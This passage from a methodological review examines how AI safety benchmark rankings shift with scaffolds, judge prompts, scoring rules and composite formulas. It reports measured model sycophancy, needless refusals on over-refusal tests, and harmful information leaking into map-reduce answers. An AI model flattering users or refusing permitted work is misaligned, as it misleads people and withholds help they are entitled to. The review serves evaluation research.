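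The number of combinations grows quickly. Three choices with three, three and two options give 18 specifications, and *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) needed 960 for a single social-science study. Because all the specifications reuse the same data, 90% agreement among them doesn't mean the conclusion has a 90% chance of being true. The specification curve also covers only the choices the researcher thought to list.

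### Six models under four set-ups

Gringras (2026) applied this method to AI safety tests in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The study tested six models on four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, a set of sycophancy questions, and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench. The models answered each question directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for example by splitting a task into steps.

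- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into parts, answer each part separately, and combine the results.

Across all models and tests, the safe rate was 75.9% for direct answers, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop with map-reduce (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) is large, but few individual results are close to that average. On the sycophancy questions, the average barely changed, although two models moved sharply in opposite directions.

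| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Opus's fall would remain a fall under any increasing transformation, so this contrast doesn't depend on the choice of scale. A company that deploys Opus with map-reduce would learn almost nothing useful from the average. Part of the pooled loss comes from the test format, because map-reduce usually removed the answer options from the partial questions. When Gringras restored the options on 200 bias and truthfulness questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, and Llama recovered none.

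A missing score changes which model looks safest overall. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest pooled safe rate for direct answers, 89.6% against 85.2% for Opus. But Gemini's rate leaves out sycophancy, the test with the lowest scores, because Gringras had to exclude results that came from a different version of Gemini. On the other three tests, Opus scores about 94%, roughly four points ahead of Gemini.

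### What the 18 and 384 specifications showed

The main specification curve covered 18 combinations of which tests and models to include and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, to between 0.51 and 0.73 times the odds for direct answers, and every result was statistically significant. A broader, exploratory curve varied nine choices across five models, producing 384 specifications, of which 256 included map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the odds in 249 of those 256, and the drop was significant in 233 (91% of the 256). The harm from map-reduce on this mix of tests is therefore a solid finding.

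The result for the multi-agent scaffold is much less stable. The scaffold lowered the safe rate by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but 74.2% of the exploratory specifications showed a significant improvement. Someone who ran a single analysis could have reported a decline or an improvement. The average effect is better described as small, because the main estimate falls within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter.

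The scoring of unreadable answers could also change the direction of a result. On the multiple-choice tests, ReAct lowered Gemini's safe rate by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they were excluded. ReAct had increased the share of Gemini's answers that were unreadable from 1.0% to 3.4%.

The choice of scorer mattered more. An earlier version of the study had used a keyword scorer, which detects refusals by looking for certain phrases. Its verdicts agreed poorly with those of a language-model judge (Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. For example, it showed DeepSeek getting 14.2 points worse on a measure of borderline requests, while the judge showed it improving by 3.6. It also put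 the rate at which harmful information leaked into partial answers at 39.3%, compared with the judge's 4.4%. Both scorers agreed on the fifth finding, that map-reduce reduces needless refusals. These results are good evidence against keyword scoring of long agent transcripts, but five findings from one study are too few to estimate how often re-scoring changes results in general.

Gringras also estimated how well a model's average here would predict its standing on other tests and scaffolds of the same kind. The measure is

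*G* = *M* / (*M* + *E*),

where *M* is the variance of the lasting differences between models, and *E* is the error variance that arises because models do relatively better on some tests and scaffolds than on others. *G* came to 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The estimates imply that lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the error in a model's average has one of about 4.5.

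The interval is too wide to show whether the composite is useless or very good. Only five models had complete results. The estimate rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test and falls to 0 using the data from before exclusions. These limits are a reason not to base a release decision on the composite, though they don't prove that safety composites are unreliable in general.

### Rankings that mostly held

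Other re-scoring studies found much more stability. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, ranked 11 methods for stopping image generators from producing unsafe pictures. The score combines safety (*S*), adherence to the prompt (*P*), image quality (*Q*) and robustness (*R*), which is how well safety survives further training on harmless images. It is a harmonic mean,

4 / (1/*S* + 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/*R*),

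so one very low component pulls the whole score down. Alam and colleagues tried nine alternative formulas. Three changed how they scaled quality and prompt adherence, three changed how steeply robustness falls as harm increases, and three gave extra weight to safety or robustness. The rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.964, and the top three methods stayed the same every time.

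Alam and colleagues say the only change in order was a swap between tenth and eleventh place. There must have been other changes, because swapping two neighbours among 11 methods gives a correlation of 0.991, and the robustness variants gave only 0.964 to 0.973. These changes are still small.

All nine variants keep the harmonic mean, so they don't test the most consequential choice, which is how to combine the components. Recalculating from the published components with an ordinary mean leaves the top seven methods in the same order. Ranking by each method's worst component instead moves the method SalUn from sixth to third. Ranking by safety alone puts the overall winner, RECE, sixth. The training images also affect the ranking. ESD, another method, ranks third after training on general images with English captions and seventh after training on images with captions in other languages. The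 ranking is therefore stable under modest changes to the formula, but less stable when the evaluator changes what the score measures.

The instructions given to a judge model are another choice that evaluators rarely report in detail. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 HarmBench requests and had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade them under 12 prompts that used the same definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful answers for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording a prompt without changing its design could move the rate by 20.1 percentage points.

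The order of the models changed far less. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged 0.89 between prompts. If there are no ties, that means about one pair in 18 changes order. Only two of the 15 pairs ever swapped places in the published rates, not counting ties. GLM-5 looked less safe than Sonnet under nine prompts, safer under two, and tied under one. Kimi K2.5 looked less safe than Sonnet under only one prompt.

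The models' order mostly stayed the same because a stricter prompt raised most models' harmful rates together. Comparing models graded under different prompts would be a serious mistake, however, because it could reverse their order. DeepSeek has a higher harmful rate than Sonnet under all 12 prompts, but DeepSeek's lowest rate (13.3%) is below Sonnet's highest (21.9%). The size of the gap between two models is also unreliable, since DeepSeek's rate exceeded GPT-4.1's by 10.1 percentage points under one prompt and by 32.3 under another.

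*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean test of models that read images and text, reports a similar result when judges are combined. On one part of the test, attack success was 30.9% when a flag from either of two judges was enough and 13.8% when both had to flag the answer. The most and least vulnerable of the 12 models were the same under all four judging rules tried.

### Changing the settings as well as the scores

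Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, found much less stability when they also changed how they ran the tests. They compared three small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on TruthfulQA, BBQ, XSTest, ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) and CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes). They varied the prompt template, the randomness of the model's word choice, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. This gave 48 combinations of settings on four tests and 12 on CrowS-Pairs.

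Their measure counts the settings in which each of two models scores higher. The smaller count, divided by the number of settings, is the share of settings that reverse the more common ranking, so it can't exceed 50%. The table gives this share for the pair of models whose ranking is least stable on each test.

| Test | All settings | Free-text scoring only | Probability scoring only |
|---|---|---|---|
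| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | Not applicable | 25.0% |

In free-text scoring, the model writes an answer and a program extracts its choice. In probability scoring, the program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. The scoring method clearly affects rankings on TruthfulQA. If no scores tied, the counts imply that one model of the least stable pair scored higher in 23 or 25 of the 36 free-text settings, while the other scored higher in all 12 probability settings.

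Prompt and decoding choices alone can reverse rankings on the other tests. On ToxiGen under probability scoring, 5 of 12 settings contradicted the majority ranking, even though only the template and the number of examples varied. On XSTest, free-text scoring alone produced all six possible orders of the three models, though one order disappeared when Li and colleagues removed the most random decoding setting. When they also removed a template that asks for step-by-step reasoning, rankings no longer reversed on CrowS-Pairs but still did on the other four tests.

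These figures probably overstate how often a clear ranking would reverse. The measure counts any lead, even one question out of about 295, or a third of a point, and the three models are similar in size. But they are still a good reason to distrust comparisons between scores from different evaluation programs. When Li and colleagues ran one model through three popular programs with nominally the same settings, its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ.

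Gringras found that GPT-5.2 and Opus swapped ranks on 70 sycophancy questions when the question format changed. GPT-5.2 led by 57.1% to 42.1% when the questions were multiple-choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models wrote their own answers. The choice of questions may explain part of the reversal, because Opus led GPT-5.2 on the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) doesn't concern safety, but it separates the effect of scoring from other differences between two coding leaderboards. The leaderboards ordered 9 of 28 pairs of submissions differently. Re-scoring one leaderboard's saved outputs with a rule like the other's cut the disagreements to 6. The scoring rule therefore accounted for about a third of the disagreements, and differences in the tasks and outputs presumably account for the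 rest.

### What predicts a reversal

Close scores are the clearest sign that a ranking may change. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and recorded how often each pair of models changed order between at least two judge prompts. The score gaps below are averages over the 12 judge prompts, calculated from the published rates.

| Pair | Average gap in harmful rate | Resamples with a reversal |
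|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9 points | 83.6% |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 2.9 points | 51.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 points | 67.9% |
| GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 5.6 points | 11.1% |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 6.0 points | 55.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2 | 8.9 points | 16.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 points | 11.7% |
| The other eight pairs | 10.2 to 24.7 points | 1.0% or less |

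Every pair of models more than ten points apart had a stable order, though that threshold depends on this judge, these prompts and this number of requests. Zhang concludes that DeepSeek remained the least safe model and MiniMax the safest. DeepSeek's last place is secure, but MiniMax's first place is less certain. Although MiniMax had the lowest rate or tied for it under every prompt in the full data, its order with GPT-4.1 changed in about half of the resamples.

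Which model has the smaller drop can depend on whether the drop is measured in points or relative to the starting score. With map-reduce, Opus lost 15.5 points from 85.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1 points from 70.2%. DeepSeek has the smaller absolute drop, but Opus has the smaller relative drop (18.2% against 21.5%). This is the only one of the 15 pairs in Gringras's pooled results where the two measures give different rankings.

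Scores on saturated tests are necessarily close together. In the open-ended version of BBQ, the five models in Gringras's study scored between 97.5% and 100% on 120 answers each, so the best and worst models were only three answers apart. Small gaps like these also allowed z-scores to change the order at the top of the HELM Safety table after HarmBench was removed.

Combining tests that measure different attributes can reverse a ranking even when the gaps between models are large. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 models on four agent-safety tests and found almost no agreement between the rankings. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings match, was 0.10. For four tests, that implies an average rank correlation of −0.2. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the tests and the safest on a third, so its rank in any composite score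 depends heavily on how the tests are weighted. *SameFact* (2026) found that nearly a third of pairwise orderings changed when models had to respond to the same safety facts in a different way.

Disputed answers are another sign that a ranking may change when an evaluation is re-scored. In Zhang's study, the harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points between judge prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. When Shaik and colleagues changed how much ambiguous answers were worth, rankings changed most on tests with many such answers.

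### Reporting practices and their costs

The easiest useful practice is to publish raw counts for each model and test under both the normal and the harder condition. This adds a few columns to a table and lets readers calculate any drop, ratio or average. Publishing the models' answers as well would let others re-score them with a different judge, but someone would have to review the answers first because some may contain harmful instructions.

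Ranking models under several rules takes almost no extra work if the rules only rearrange existing scores, as in SPQR's nine variants. Changing the judge takes more work. Zhang's 12 judge prompts required 28,812 judgments, about twelve times as many as a single prompt, but no new answers from the models. Changing the test settings takes the most work. Li and colleagues needed 1,764 runs, compared with 15 for one setting per model and test.

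An evaluator can also make a ranking look stable by re-scoring with only similar formulas, or fragile by including formulas nobody would use. Li and colleagues propose a standard card on which evaluators disclose their settings, but acknowledge that someone who chooses the range of settings can game the card. A sensible minimum would be to re-score with one different kind of average and one different judge, and to give a reason for each choice.

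Intervals need little extra computation, but they may leave a leaderboard without a clear order. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between any two models after correcting for multiple comparisons. That makes it harder for a buyer to choose, but twenty separate ranks would imply differences the study did not establish. Halving the width of the intervals takes about four times as many test cases, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't fix a composite whose tests disagree. Gringras estimates that raising *G* from 0.251 to 0.51 would take 12 tests and 8 set-ups, or 96 combinations per model instead of 16.

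Choosing the main rule in advance prevents an evaluator from picking whichever one gives the preferred winner. Gringras had registered a language-model judge before collecting data, so readers could see that the keyword scorer in the earlier version departed from the plan. But early plans contain mistakes. The questions first registered as a sycophancy test measured factual knowledge instead, and Gringras later added a replacement test. Gringras also planned to run 1,000 to 2,000 specifications but ran 18 and 384. Evaluators should expect to depart from their plans and should publish a list of the departures, as Gringras did.

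A specification curve doesn't always reveal scoring errors, so someone still has to read a sample of the answers. In a side experiment, Gringras's scoring program counted the word "I" at the start of a sentence as a multiple-choice answer. The gap between two agent frameworks was 48 points with this error and 15 points after it was corrected. Comparing the raw answers with their scores revealed the error, which the specification curve had not shown.
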